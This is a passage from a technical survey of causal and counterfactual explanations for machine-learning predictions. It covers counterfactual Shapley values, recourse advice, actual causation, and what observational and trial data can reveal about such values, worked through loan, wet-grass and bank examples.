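Counterfactual SHAP starts with such a search and then computes Shapley values. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* keeps the marginal value function but draws the replacement values from counterfactual points found for each input. In the experiments, these points are the 100 nearest neighbours with the other outcome. The method suits an applicant who asks why the model rejected them when it accepted similar people. If we compare C with B, who also skipped the course but has a high income, income gets −1 and the course gets 0.

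A Shapley value doesn't show in which direction to change a feature. Two applicants can have the same Shapley value for a feature that one should increase and the other should decrease. Counterfactual SHAP therefore adds a sign for each feature, which is positive if the comparison group's average for that feature is higher than the applicant's value. On three public datasets, the method did better than other attributions on a measure of how well they guide a user towards overturning a decision. Like the nearest-input search, it doesn't account for how changing one feature might change another.

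*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) extends this to groups of people. The method uses optimal transport to match a set of rejected inputs to a set of counterfactual points, making the total squared distance between matches as small as possible. Each person's matches then serve as that person's comparison group. Counterfactual SHAP is the special case in which the search supplies the matches. The resulting attributions help remove unnecessary changes from the original suggestions. Across four datasets, the method reached the same target outputs with 26% to 45% of the changes. The paper also proves that its value function measures the causal effect of an intervention, but the intervention overwrites only the model's inputs, as in the account by Janzing and colleagues.

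In Watson's rational Shapley values, the comparison group depends on what the user wants to do. The best group is the one whose attributions lead the user to the action with the highest expected benefit. One of Watson's examples is Ruth, whose loan application scores 0.73 when approval requires 0.74. The average score is 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values explain why she did slightly better than average, which doesn't help her. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants from a similar demographic background. In this comparison, the length of her loan, about twice the group's average, counts against her, with a value of −0.115 on a log-odds scale. Her age counts against her even more, at −0.168, but she can't change it.

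Watson's other example is harder to accept as an explanation. Two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical records and the same predicted progression of diabetes, but Bert refuses to give up bread and pasta, while Ernie refuses to give up meat. Watson compares them with different groups, so body mass index gets an attribution of 94.9 for Bert and 42.6 for Ernie, while blood pressure gets 29.2 for Bert and 66.9 for Ernie. These differences may be sensible when recommending a diet, but they make little sense as an account of what raised the prediction, since the model received the same numbers for both men and no information about their food preferences.

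### Advice for the next application

*Recourse* is advice on how to get a better decision. American lenders must state the principal reasons when they deny credit, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* points out that this rule assumes applicants can tell from the reasons what they need to change. Applicants often can't tell, even if the reasons are correct.

C's counterfactual Shapley values are −1/3 for income and −1/6 for the course, so the main reason for the rejection is C's low income. But C can't simply decide to have a high income, whereas C can sign up for the course. A reason may also be a past event that nobody can undo, such as a missed payment.

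Good advice also depends on how features affect one another. Suppose a lender adds up income and savings, and an applicant who saves a quarter of any extra income is $10,000 short of the total needed for approval. Earning $8,000 more is enough, because savings then rise by $2,000. If we treated the features as independent, we would advise the applicant to earn $10,000 more.

Karimi and colleagues therefore treat each recommendation as an intervention on the person and look for the least demanding one that is likely enough to work. They calculate its effect in two ways. The individualised version infers the person's noise terms by abduction and keeps them fixed. The subpopulation version averages over people who match the person on every feature that the action can't affect. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) notes that the individualised version requires the full SCM, while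 the subpopulation version requires only the causal graph.

If C takes the course, the individualised chance of a loan is 2/3. The course affects income, and C has no other features to match on, so the subpopulation is everyone, and the subpopulation chance is 3/4. An adviser who recommends only actions with at least a 70% chance of success would recommend the course based on the subpopulation chance but not the individualised chance.

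The individualised figure is better if the equations are right. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, unless the features that the person changes affect no other features. They also tested how much wrong equations matter, on simulated loan applications with seven variables and a simple linear classifier:

| Source of the recommendation | Worked for | Average cost |
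|---|---|---|
| Individualised, true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Individualised, linear equations fitted to data | 19% | 15.4 |
| Individualised, average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Subpopulation, estimated from data | 94% | 23.7 |

Subpopulation advice requires people to change their features more, relative to each feature's range, because it has to work for a whole group. It is safer when the noise doesn't just add to the effect of the causes. In a smaller simulation with noise of that kind, subpopulation advice worked for everyone, while advice based on averaging over equations with additive noise worked for 95% and advice based on a single fitted curve worked for 70%.

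Even with the right equations, the individualised version assumes that a person's noise will be the same next time. Karimi and colleagues recommend it when the noise reflects lasting traits, and the subpopulation version when the noise includes circumstances that may change between applications. If C's type reflects aptitude, C will get a loan with probability 2/3 after the course and 0 without it. If C's type reflects this year's job market, and next year's is a fresh draw, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. In the second case, C is more likely to get the loan with or without the course, but the course raises the probability by less.

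The distinction matters even more for someone who took the course and still has a low income, which makes them a "never" type. If that is a lasting trait, the course will never help them, but if it reflects a bad year for jobs, they have a 3/4 chance of a high income next year without doing anything further.

We can test these predictions, unlike the claim that C would have got the loan. A lender could offer the course to a random half of the rejected applicants with C's record and compare the two halves a year later. Advice is about the effects of causes, which Dawid describes in the interview as hypothetical forecasting. Abduction is useful in advice because an applicant's record is evidence about their future.

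The lender may also change its model in the meantime, possibly because of the advice itself. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for the degree makes people better engineers, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and it can be faked with software tools. If many rejected applicants follow advice to be more active on GitHub, activity stops indicating skill. After the company retrains its model, the new version may ignore GitHub altogether and again reject the applicants who took the advice.

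König and colleagues call a recourse method performatively valid if the retrained model never rejects anyone the original model accepts. They prove that a method is performatively valid if, once we know people's new features, also knowing which advice they followed doesn't help us predict whether they are qualified. In the GitHub case it helps a great deal, because someone who raised their activity on advice is less likely to be skilled than someone who was always that active.

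König and colleagues prefer improvement-focused recourse, which looks for the easiest action that is likely to make the person *qualified*. Nearest-input explanations and ordinary causal recourse look for the easiest action that changes the prediction, so they can recommend changing a sign of skill without improving the skill itself. In the experiments, recommendations from these two methods often stopped working after the model was retrained, while those from improvement-focused recourse stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

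A correct answer to the but-for question would not have protected the applicants, because the company would have invited them last year if they had been more active on GitHub, but the same activity may not help them at all when they apply again.

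## What a local causal explanation should satisfy

So far we have mostly judged value functions by single cases, such as B's −0.125 for a course that would have made no difference. Lee and colleagues propose three general requirements for any method that scores how much each feature contributed to one outcome: causal admissibility, causal explanatory power and causal normality. They prove that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three, and argue that no earlier method does.

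### No credit without a possible effect

Causal admissibility requires a score of zero for any feature that could not have affected the outcome, given what we know about the individual. In symbols, feature i must get zero if

Y_{z, xᵢ′}(u) = Y_{z, xᵢ}(u)

for every unit u that fits the evidence, every alternative value xᵢ′ and every setting z of other features. B's record fits only the "always" type, whose income and loan don't depend on the course, so B's course must get zero. Interventional values violate this requirement for B, as they do for the flu-shot patient and the well-rested student.

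The formula in Lee and colleagues' report has z set *all* the other features at once. Taken literally, this would rule out credit for indirect causes. The course would have to get zero instead of 1/6, because it makes no difference to A once we fix A's income. The theorem needs the broader reading used in both the explanation in words and the proof, where z can set any number of the other features, including none.

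A counterfactual Shapley value is an average of contributions, and each contribution compares the outcomes before and after we change the feature in a unit that fits the evidence. If no such change can affect the outcome, every contribution is zero, so the value is zero too.

### Credit for every possible cause

A method that gives every feature a score of zero is admissible but useless. Causal explanatory power therefore requires a method to give a feature a nonzero score whenever any admissible method does. One admissible method gives 1 to every feature that could have made a difference and 0 to the rest, so every feature that could have made a difference must get a nonzero score.

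The probability of necessity fails this test in the earlier wet grass example. Either the rain or the sprinkler alone would have wet the grass, so each has a probability of necessity of zero and neither counts as a cause.

Now suppose that the rain and the sprinkler are independent coin flips. In the counterfactual value function, changing only one of them has no effect, so v({rain}) = v({sprinkler}) = 0. Changing both gives v({rain, sprinkler}) = 1/4, because neither is present on a quarter of baseline days. Each therefore gets

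½ × 0 + ½ × (1/4 − 0) = 0.125.

Interventional values are also 0.125, since neither feature causes the other.

Counterfactual Shapley values have only the weak form of explanatory power, which can fail for some models but almost surely holds for a randomly chosen one. If a feature can make a difference, at least one of its contributions is nonzero, so their average can be zero only if positive and negative contributions cancel exactly. The proof lets contributions vary freely over the real numbers, so it doesn't directly cover yes-or-no outcomes, where each contribution is −1, 0 or 1.

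### When direct and indirect effects cancel

Lee and colleagues illustrate the exception with the linear model from the earlier sections, where the credit for X1 is (2α + βγ)x1/2. This credit is zero whenever α = −βγ/2, even though X1 then has both a direct and a total effect.

For example, suppose each hour of training directly raises a salesperson's sales by 1 but leaves one less hour for phone calls, which bring in 2 sales an hour. Then α = 1, β = 2 and γ = −1. For someone with two more hours of training than average, the direct effect is +2 and the total effect is −2. The Shapley value averages the two and assigns the training zero, although the extra training reduced sales by two.

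Effects rarely cancel exactly, but near-cancellation is almost as misleading. If an hour of calls brought in 2.1 sales, the training would take away 2.2 sales but get a value of only −0.1.

To fix this, Lee and colleagues propose reporting the variance of the contributions alongside their mean. The contributions vary with the order of the features, the baseline person and the individual's possible noise. If the mean and variance are both zero, every contribution that can occur is zero. The pair therefore has the strong form of explanatory power, which allows no exceptions. If training hours have a variance of 1 in the population, the salesperson's pair is (0, 5).

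A reader can tell from the 5 that the training mattered, but not how. The variance also includes ordinary differences between baseline persons. If training took no time away from calls, the pair would be (2, 1), and the variance would still be positive even though no effects cancel. A reader would need the direct and indirect effects separately, as Heskes and colleagues report them, to see that a benefit and a drawback offset each other.

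### More credit for unusual causes

Causal normality requires that, all else equal, a feature with a positive effect get more credit when its actual value is more unusual. If the effect is negative, the credit should become more negative. Lee and colleagues base this requirement on work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that people look for causes among events that could easily have been otherwise.

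This is why lightning got 0.985 and oxygen 0.005 in the earlier fire example. If lightning has probability p and oxygen has probability q, independently, the values are

φ(lightning) = ½ (1 − p)(1 + q),

φ(oxygen) = ½ (1 − q)(1 + p).

The rarer lightning is, the more often the baseline lacks it, and the more often removing it prevents the fire. In the general proof, too, the contributions stay the same but the positive ones get more weight.

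"Everything else" has to include how common the other features are. Lightning gets 0.33 when p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, but 0.475 when p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, even though lightning is more common in the second case. The formal definition of abnormality in the report's appendix has its inequalities the wrong way round, so common causes would count as abnormal. Reversing them restores the intended meaning.

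Normality suits everyday explanations better than questions of responsibility. Suppose a factory pollutes a town's water, 99% of residents drink it, and one of them falls ill because of it. Only 1% of the people in the baseline avoided the water, so the counterfactual Shapley value of drinking it is 0.01. A court would be unlikely to reduce the factory's liability just because it had polluted nearly everyone's water. If the baseline is fixed at clean water instead, the value is 1, but it no longer depends on how common the pollution is, which violates normality.

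### Necessity and sufficiency as separate scores

LEWIS, a method that Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi introduced in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021), uses probabilities of causation directly, without Shapley values. It gives each feature a necessity score, a sufficiency score, and a third score that combines the two. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the necessity score as the probability that the prediction would change if the feature's value were lower, and the sufficiency score as the probability that it would change if the value were higher. If a feature's values have no natural order, LEWIS infers one from the model's outputs.

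In the loan example, the course has a necessity of 2/3 among people who took it and got the loan, and a sufficiency of 2/3 among people who did neither. For half of the population it is both necessary and sufficient. Income scores 1 on all three measures.

On a day with no rain and dry grass, rain would certainly have made the grass wet, so its sufficiency is 1. The sprinkler's sufficiency is 1 for the same reason. Both have a necessity of 0, so either was enough to wet the grass and neither was needed. I think this describes the case better than 0.125 each.

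Rain's necessity of 0 depends on knowing that the sprinkler was on. LEWIS works with groups. Among all rainy days with wet grass, the sprinkler was off half the time, so rain has a necessity of 1/2 in that group. LEWIS can also score a set of features that the user chooses. On days with both rain and the sprinkler, the two together have a necessity of 1, but the user has to think of testing them together.

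Lightning and oxygen both have a necessity of 1 for the fire. Lightning has a sufficiency of 0.99 and oxygen 0.01, because oxygen is nearly always present when lightning strikes, while lightning is rarely present when oxygen is. The scores separate the two causes but don't meet the normality requirement, because lightning's sufficiency depends on how common oxygen is and would not change if lightning became more frequent.

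### Actual causation

Theories of actual causation address which events caused a particular outcome, usually with a yes or a no for each candidate. The best-known definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the modified version that *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* uses, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. the facts and the outcome really occurred;
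2. changing all the facts in the set would have changed the outcome, perhaps while we hold some other variables, called witnesses, at their actual values;
3. no smaller set of facts meets these two conditions.

The only cause of the wet grass is the rain and the sprinkler together, and each is part of that cause. Hana Chockler and Halpern turned such judgments into degrees of responsibility. A fact gets 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on it. Rain gets 1/2, since the sprinkler has to be off before the rain matters, while lightning and oxygen get 1 each. The same paper cites experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which this account predicted how people assign responsibility more accurately than competing psychological models did.

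Witnesses matter in the earlier case of the bank that checks only men's credit and rejects all other applicants. It rejected a woman with bad credit. Had she been a man, she would have failed the credit check and still been rejected. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a check, changing her gender gets her the loan. Changing only her credit does not get her the loan under any choice of witnesses, so her gender is the only actual cause.

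The bank rejects anyone who is a woman or has bad credit, just as the grass gets wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on. As functions of their two features, the cases are identical. With half of applicants male and half with good credit, counterfactual Shapley values have to treat them alike:

| Fact | Necessity | Sufficiency | Actual cause? | Counterfactual Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, with the sprinkler on | 0 | 1 | Only together with the sprinkler | 0.125 |
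| Lightning | 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.985 |
| Oxygen | 1 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.005 |
| The woman's gender | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.125 |
| The woman's bad credit | 0 | 1 | No | 0.125 |

The necessity column uses everything we know about the case, and the last two rows explain the rejection.

Counterfactual Shapley values can separate gender from credit if we add the result of the check as a third feature. Gender then gets a value of 1/6 for the rejection, while the credit record and the check result get 1/24 each. These sum to 1/4, as the two earlier values of 0.125 did. The choice of features can therefore partly serve the same purpose as witnesses in actual causation. However, the woman's credit record still gets a small share, whereas it gets none under the Halpern–Pearl definition.

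### Averaging over witnesses

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* proposes a score between these two approaches, called probabilistic causal impact. To score a feature, we randomly choose a unit, a set of suspected causes that includes the feature, and a set of witnesses. We hold the witnesses fixed and compute the outcome twice, once with the suspected causes at their actual values and once with alternative values. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the probability that the actual values produce the outcome and the alternatives do not.

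The Halpern–Pearl definition requires only one working set of witnesses, however far-fetched. Suppose one person drops a lit match beside a petrol pump. Another drops one two hundred feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps. Under the definition, both matches are actual causes of the fires that follow. An average over circumstances that gives little weight to unlikely ones can assign the second person less responsibility.

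The paper tests the score on a less predictable version of the bank. This bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone else. Men who fail the check still get the loan 5% of the time, and women who pass are refused 10% of the time. The bank has rejected a woman and a man who both have bad credit.

| Score for the rejection | Woman: gender | Woman: credit | Man: gender | Man: credit |
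|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.90 |
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 | −0.107 | 0.343 |
| Causal impact, no witnesses | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.228 |
| Causal impact, failed check as witness | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

The paper argues that gender should outrank credit for the woman, because the bank probably never looked at her credit record. Only the last row has this ranking. Her counterfactual Shapley values are the same as her SHAP values because a woman with bad credit never gets this loan, so we can't infer anything about the noise from her rejection, and abduction changes nothing.

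The published scores in the last row are smaller than the paper's definition implies. For the woman, the 2/3 probability of choosing the feature as a suspect appears twice in the calculation. Counting it once gives 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

More seriously, the order depends on having the right witness. If the failed check is not available as a witness, credit comes first. The paper recommends making every variable except the suspects and the outcome available as a witness by default. It acknowledges that a bad choice of settings can shift the scores without any warning in the output.

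The bank calculation also skips abduction and draws the noise from the whole population. If we score A's course this way, with no other suspects and no witnesses, its score is 1/2, the share of "if trained" types in the population, but the share among people with A's record is 2/3.

### Changing the noise instead of the equations

All of these methods change a feature by replacing its equation. The backtracking counterfactuals that Strobl considers keep the equations and change the noise instead.

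The two approaches give different answers when we ask whether the second lender in the loan example, who approves everyone who took the course and ignores income, would still have given A the loan if A's income had been low. If we replace the equation for income, A would still have got the loan, because A still took the course. If we backtrack, we could draw a new coin result and type at random from people with low incomes. Three quarters of them did not take the course, so A would have been refused the loan with probability 3/4.

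Drawing the noise afresh ignores A's record and turns the counterfactual into an ordinary observational probability. We could instead prefer small changes to A's noise. If A is an "if trained" type, either of two changes would have been enough to make A's income low. With a different coin result, A would have skipped the course, and with a change of type to "never", A would have taken it. Whether A would have taken the course therefore depends on which change we consider smaller.

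Any rule that allows the coin to change can credit income for a decision that income cannot affect, which violates admissibility. Backtracking is better suited to working out how a different situation could have arisen. It also avoids combinations that the equations rule out, such as the never-married husband in the census data.

### How much the requirements settle

Lee and colleagues chose the requirements that their own method meets, and the developers of the score that passes the test at the bank also designed that test. Meeting either set of requirements is therefore weaker evidence for a method than it would be if somebody else had chosen them, though this doesn't make the requirements wrong.

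The three requirements also allow many different attributions. Doubling every counterfactual Shapley value would still satisfy them. Weighting all coalitions equally would too, since the proofs only need the weights to be positive. Admissibility and explanatory power determine which features get zero, and normality compares the same feature across two models. None of the three determines how to divide credit between two features of the same individual, which is mostly what people use attributions to learn.

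Lee and colleagues compare earlier methods against the requirements, and I disagree with some of their verdicts. They say that explanations based on actual causation don't satisfy normality. But *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* points out that Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed an account in 2015 that grades actual causes by how normal the circumstances are, although it only ranks the causes and doesn't give them numbers. Lee and colleagues also list LIME, which fits a simple linear model to outputs near one input, as admissible. Yet in their own exam example, they say that LIME gives credit to sleep that made no difference.

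The comparison also lists actual causation as having explanatory power, but the bank example is a counterexample. Changing the woman's credit record would have mattered if she had been a man. By Lee and colleagues' definition, the record could therefore have made a difference and must receive some attribution, but the Halpern–Pearl definition gives it none. Requiring explanatory power therefore means taking a side in a philosophical dispute. Someone who thinks that a credit record nobody looked at played no part in the rejection has to reject the requirement, at least in its strong form.

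One number per feature also hides interactions. Suppose plant growth increases by 1/4 if it rains and by another 1/4 if the sprinkler is on, and both are again coin flips. On a day with both, rain and the sprinkler each get 0.125, as they do for the wet grass. Yet stopping the rain would have reduced the growth but not kept the grass dry. The variances differ, at about 0.016 for the growth and 0.109 for the grass, but few readers could infer the interaction from them.

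The natural total effects of all sets of features would show the detail that a shorter explanation omits, but with ten features there are 1,023 sets to report for each baseline. Lee and colleagues accept this loss of detail because they want an explanation short enough for a person to take in.

### Are Shapley values the wrong tool?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva reject Shapley values as explanations, whether or not the value function is causal. They use a logical standard, based on minimal sets of an individual's feature values that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones, even in the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for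 Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

A relevant feature can get a Shapley value of 0. Suppose a lender checks only the payslips of employees and only the accounts of self-employed people. It approves an employee who has good payslips and, from a side business, good accounts. Employment status is relevant because being an employee with good payslips guarantees approval, and neither fact does so alone. But if all three features are independent coin flips, good payslips get 3/8, good accounts get 1/8 and employment status gets 0, because being an employee helps people who have only good payslips as much as it hurts people who have only good accounts.

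The opposite error occurs when it rained, the sprinkler was off and the grass is wet. Rain alone guarantees wet grass, so the sprinkler is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −0.125. No feature causes another in either example, so the counterfactual values are the same as the marginal ones.

Lee and colleagues respond to this criticism by reporting the variance alongside the score. Employment status has a score of 0 and a variance of 1/6, so the zero no longer suggests that it is irrelevant. This doesn't help with the sprinkler, whose score should arguably be zero. Their admissibility requirement doesn't exclude the sprinkler's score of −0.125 either, because turning the sprinkler on would have mattered on a day without rain.

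One can also reply that there is no reason to expect relevance and Shapley values to match, because relevance is about what guarantees the prediction, while a Shapley value is an average over changes to the features. I think this is mathematically correct. But Huang and Marques-Silva's practical worry is that people will look for the causes of a prediction in the wrong features, and a person who reads −0.125 beside "sprinkler off" may well do that.

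*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from counting every coalition. Counting them all makes sense when players can form any team, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count in an explanation. The sprinkler's −0.125 does come entirely from the order in which we change the rain first, so it would disappear if we excluded days without rain.

However, the same rule would give the wrong answer when it rained *and* the sprinkler was on. The sprinkler's credit of 0.125 then also comes entirely from the order in which we change the rain first, so the rule would remove it too. By symmetry, the rain would lose its credit, and the wet grass would again have no cause. A rule for excluding coalitions therefore has to depend on what actually happened in each case, as the choice of witnesses does in actual causation.

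## What data can and cannot reveal about counterfactual values

So far, every counterfactual value has come from an SCM stipulated in an example. The loan example also lists how common each hidden type is. A real lender would have only records of who took the course and what each person earns, and perhaps data from a trial that assigned the course by coin flip. Neither reveals anyone's type, because nobody both takes the course and goes without it.

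### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Lee and colleagues describe two SCMs in which X1 and U2 are independent fair coin flips and Y = X2. They differ only in the equation for X2:

- In the XOR model, X2 = X1 XOR U2, which is 1 when exactly one of X1 and U2 is 1.
- In the separate model, X2 = U2, so X1 affects nothing.

Both models produce the same data, in which X1 and X2 look like independent fair coins and Y copies X2. Every experiment also gives the same result in both models. If we set X1 to either value, X2 remains a fair coin. If we set X2, Y copies it and X1 remains a fair coin.

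Now take an individual for whom X1, X2 and Y are all 1. In the XOR model, abduction gives U2 = 0, so Y would have been 0 if X1 had been 0. In the separate model, U2 = 1 and X1 makes no difference. Half of all baseline persons have X1 = 0, so v({X1}) is 1/2 in the XOR model and 0 in the separate model. Both v({X2}) and v({X1, X2}) are 1/2 in either model. The counterfactual credit for X1 is therefore

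½ (1/2 − 0) + ½ (1/2 − 1/2) = 0.25

in the XOR model and 0 in the separate model. (Lee and colleagues print 1/2 for the XOR model because their calculation fixes the baseline at 0 instead of drawing it from the population.) The interventional credit for X1 is 0 in both models, since setting X1 never changes the average of Y.

Lee and colleagues compare the XOR model to an investor who makes money by buying a stock instead of betting against it. The choice explains the gain, even if buying pays off no more often than betting against it. In the separate model, X1 is like an unrelated coin flip that happened to land on heads. Lee and colleagues argue that a method that cannot distinguish these cases should report a range, here from 0 to 0.25, rather than exactly zero.

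The pair illustrates Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem, which says that data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never determine the answers to every question at the next. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that there are exceptional SCMs for which interventional data do determine the counterfactuals. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) identifies fully deterministic SCMs as the simplest case. If a trial found that everyone with the course had a high income and nobody without it did, we would know what would have happened to each person otherwise. The same paper shows that observational data, one level down, never determine all the effects of interventions without further assumptions.

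*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) reports another exception. For a language model, all three levels give the same distributions if we condition only on the root variable of the causal graph. The result does not extend to explaining a particular text the model has written, since we would then condition on the text as well.

### Observational data alone

Lee and colleagues also prove that observational data give no information about any counterfactual Shapley value (the "explanatory impossibility theorem"). They assume that all variables are binary, that we observe all the features and the outcome, and that every combination of their values has positive probability. They place no restrictions on the causal structure, so hidden common causes are possible.

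The proof constructs two SCMs that both reproduce the data. One makes the feature's contributions for the individual as large as possible, and the other makes them as small as possible. In the course example, the people who took the course and have a high income could all be "if trained" types, or they could all be "always" types. If a person's type can influence whether they take the course, both possibilities fit the data, so the lender can't tell from the records whether the course made any difference to these people.

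"No information" is slightly too strong, because the data show how common each feature value is. A feature contributes nothing when the baseline person has the same value as the individual. If 99% of people share the individual's value, the feature's average contribution to a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.01 in size, whatever the SCM.

The theorem also doesn't cover deterministic models, because some combinations of inputs and output never occur in them. For example, the lender never rejects anyone with a high income. Since we know the lender's formula, we can work out that A's credit for the course lies between 0 and 1/4 under any causal structure.

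### Bounds for the loan applicants

Random assignment of the course rules out a hidden common cause, which narrows the range. Let P(y_x) be the probability of the outcome if everyone has the cause and P(y_x′) the probability if nobody does. The probability of necessity (PN), the chance that the outcome depended on the cause, then satisfies

max(0, 1 − P(y_x′) / P(y_x)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − P(y_x′)) / P(y_x)).

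We get the lower bound by assuming that as many people as possible would get the outcome either way, and the upper bound by assuming that as few as possible would.

In the loan example, 3/4 of people have a high income with the course and 1/4 without it. The original table of types leaves out people whose income the course would lower, perhaps because they would give up a promising job to attend. Call their share d. The two trial results then fix the other shares:

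- "always": 1/4 − d
- "if trained": 1/2 + d
- "never": 1/4 − d

No share can be negative, so d can be anything from 0 to 1/4.

A took the course and has a high income, so A is an "if trained" type with probability (1/2 + d) / (3/4). This is between 2/3 and 1, which matches the formula for PN. Half of the baseline people did not take the course, and the course matters in only one of the two orders, so A's credit for the course is a quarter of this probability, or 1/6 + d/3.

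B has a high income without the course, so B is either an "always" type or, with probability 4d, someone whose income the course would lower. B's credit for not taking the course is a quarter of that probability, or d, which is the share of people whom the course would harm.

| Applicant | Chance that the loan depended on the actual course status | Counterfactual value of the course | Interventional value of the course |
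|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 to 1 | 1/6 to 1/4 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/4 | −0.125 |

Both interventional values lie outside the range of possible counterfactual values, so we can rule them out as measures of what the course did for A or B without knowing the types. Lee and colleagues show that this pattern is general. When one feature affects the outcome only through a second feature, the outcome always equals that second feature, and there is no confounding, the first feature's interventional value for a positive outcome never exceeds the lower bound of its counterfactual value.

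A larger trial would estimate 3/4 and 1/4 more precisely but would not narrow the ranges further. The ranges are also linked because d is the same for everyone, so if A's value is 1/4, B's must be too.

The flu patient's value of 0 also depended on the assumption that the shot never causes flu. In a trial, 1% of people with the shot and 91% of people without it would get flu. We could not tell from these rates whether the patient belongs to a small group whom the shot makes ill, so the patient's value could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

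### Assumptions that narrow the range

If we assume that the course never lowers anyone's income, then d = 0, and the values are again 1/6 for A and 0 for B. Data could refute this assumption by showing that fewer people have high incomes with the course than without it, but data can't confirm it. The actual results fit any d up to 1/4.

*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) finds that the range can also shrink substantially under a weaker assumption, that a person's outcomes with and without the cause are positively related. For the course, this means that people who would earn well without it are at least as likely as others to earn well with it. At least 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 of the population are then "always" types, so d is at most 1/16.

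Li and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the noise for different inputs is independent for their reinforcement-learning agents. If a counterfactual sequence of events reaches the same state and action as the actual one, they reuse what actually happened next. Otherwise they draw a new result at random. Under this assumption, the loan applicants' incomes with and without the course would be independent, so d would be exactly 1/16.

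| Assumption about incomes with and without the course | Course's value for A | Course's value for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Positively related | 0.167 to 0.1875 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| Independent | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| The course never lowers income | 0.167 | 0 |

Li and colleagues point out that their assumption doesn't restrict the agent's environment, since every environment of the kind they study has an SCM with independent noise and the same optimal policy. This is a good reason to use the assumption when training an agent to find that policy. It doesn't justify using the assumption to explain a loan decision, because the other assumptions in the table fit the same data and give B different values.

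Sometimes further measurements can replace an assumption. Suppose an aptitude test divides the population into two equal groups. In the high-aptitude group, everyone has a high income with the course and half do without it. In the low-aptitude group, half have a high income with the course and nobody does without it. The overall figures are still 3/4 with the course and 1/4 without it, but we can now tell that the course harms nobody, because everyone in the high-aptitude group has a high income with it and nobody in the low-aptitude group has one without it.

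Combining a trial with records of people's own choices can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) recounts that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived tight bounds from such combinations in 2000, with no assumptions about the causal structure. Suppose a trial finds that 250 in every 1,000 people would have a high income without the course. When people choose for themselves, 500 in 1,000 skip it, and 250 of those 500 have high incomes. These 250 are everyone who would have a high income without the course, so none of the 500 who chose it would have had one without it. The probability of necessity is therefore exactly 1 for the high earners among those who chose the course. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that closed formulas give the narrowest possible ranges from such data for causes and outcomes with any number of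 values.

### Recovering the noise

When a variable is continuous, we can often get a single counterfactual value by restricting how the noise enters its equation. If the noise is additive, we find it by subtracting the expected value from the observed value, as with A's savings. If the equation instead increases with a single noise term, we can find the noise from a person's rank among people with the same values of the causes. We then compute the counterfactual by giving the person the same rank among people with the changed values.

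Suppose that incomes average $50,000 with the course and $40,000 without it, with standard deviations of $6,000 and $3,000. Both distributions are bell-shaped, and A earns $56,000, one standard deviation above the average. If the noise were additive, A would have earned $46,000 without the course, but additive noise would also make the two standard deviations equal, and they are not. If A keeps the same rank, A would have earned $43,000. If the ranks instead reverse, perhaps because the traits that help people after the course hold them back without it, A would have earned $37,000. Both assumptions about rank fit the data perfectly, but if the lender requires $42,000, A keeps the loan only under the first.

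An SCM's observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions together contain all of its causal information, as *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) explains. Measuring the noise on a different scale changes none of these distributions, so we don't need to recover the noise terms in their original form. But equations that fit the same data can have different counterfactual distributions, which makes these distributions difficult to recover.

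*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) assumes additive noise for every feature. The method divides a prediction among the features by adding up the effects of small changes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, including effects through other features. If the causal graph omits a hidden common cause, its influence ends up in the noise terms, and the method wrongly counts it as part of the affected feature's direct effect.

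### Bounds in larger models

Every noisy link between a cause and an outcome adds uncertainty. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* works through a chain X → M → Y in which all three variables are observed to be 1. M equals 1 with probability 0.6 when X is 1 and 0.3 when X is 0. Y equals 1 with probability 0.8 when M is 1 and 0.2 when M is 0.

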